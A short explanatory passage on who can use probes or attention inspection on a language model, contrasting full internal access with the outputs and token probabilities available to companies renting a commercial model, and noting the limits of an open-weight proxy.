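Only someone with access to the model's internals can use a probe or read its attention. A company that rents a commercial model usually sees only the replies and perhaps some token probabilities, so it can ask the model a question but can't see where the heads attend. It could run an open-weight model on the same text, but the attention would reflect the open-weight model's judgment, and that model would have to process the whole text first.
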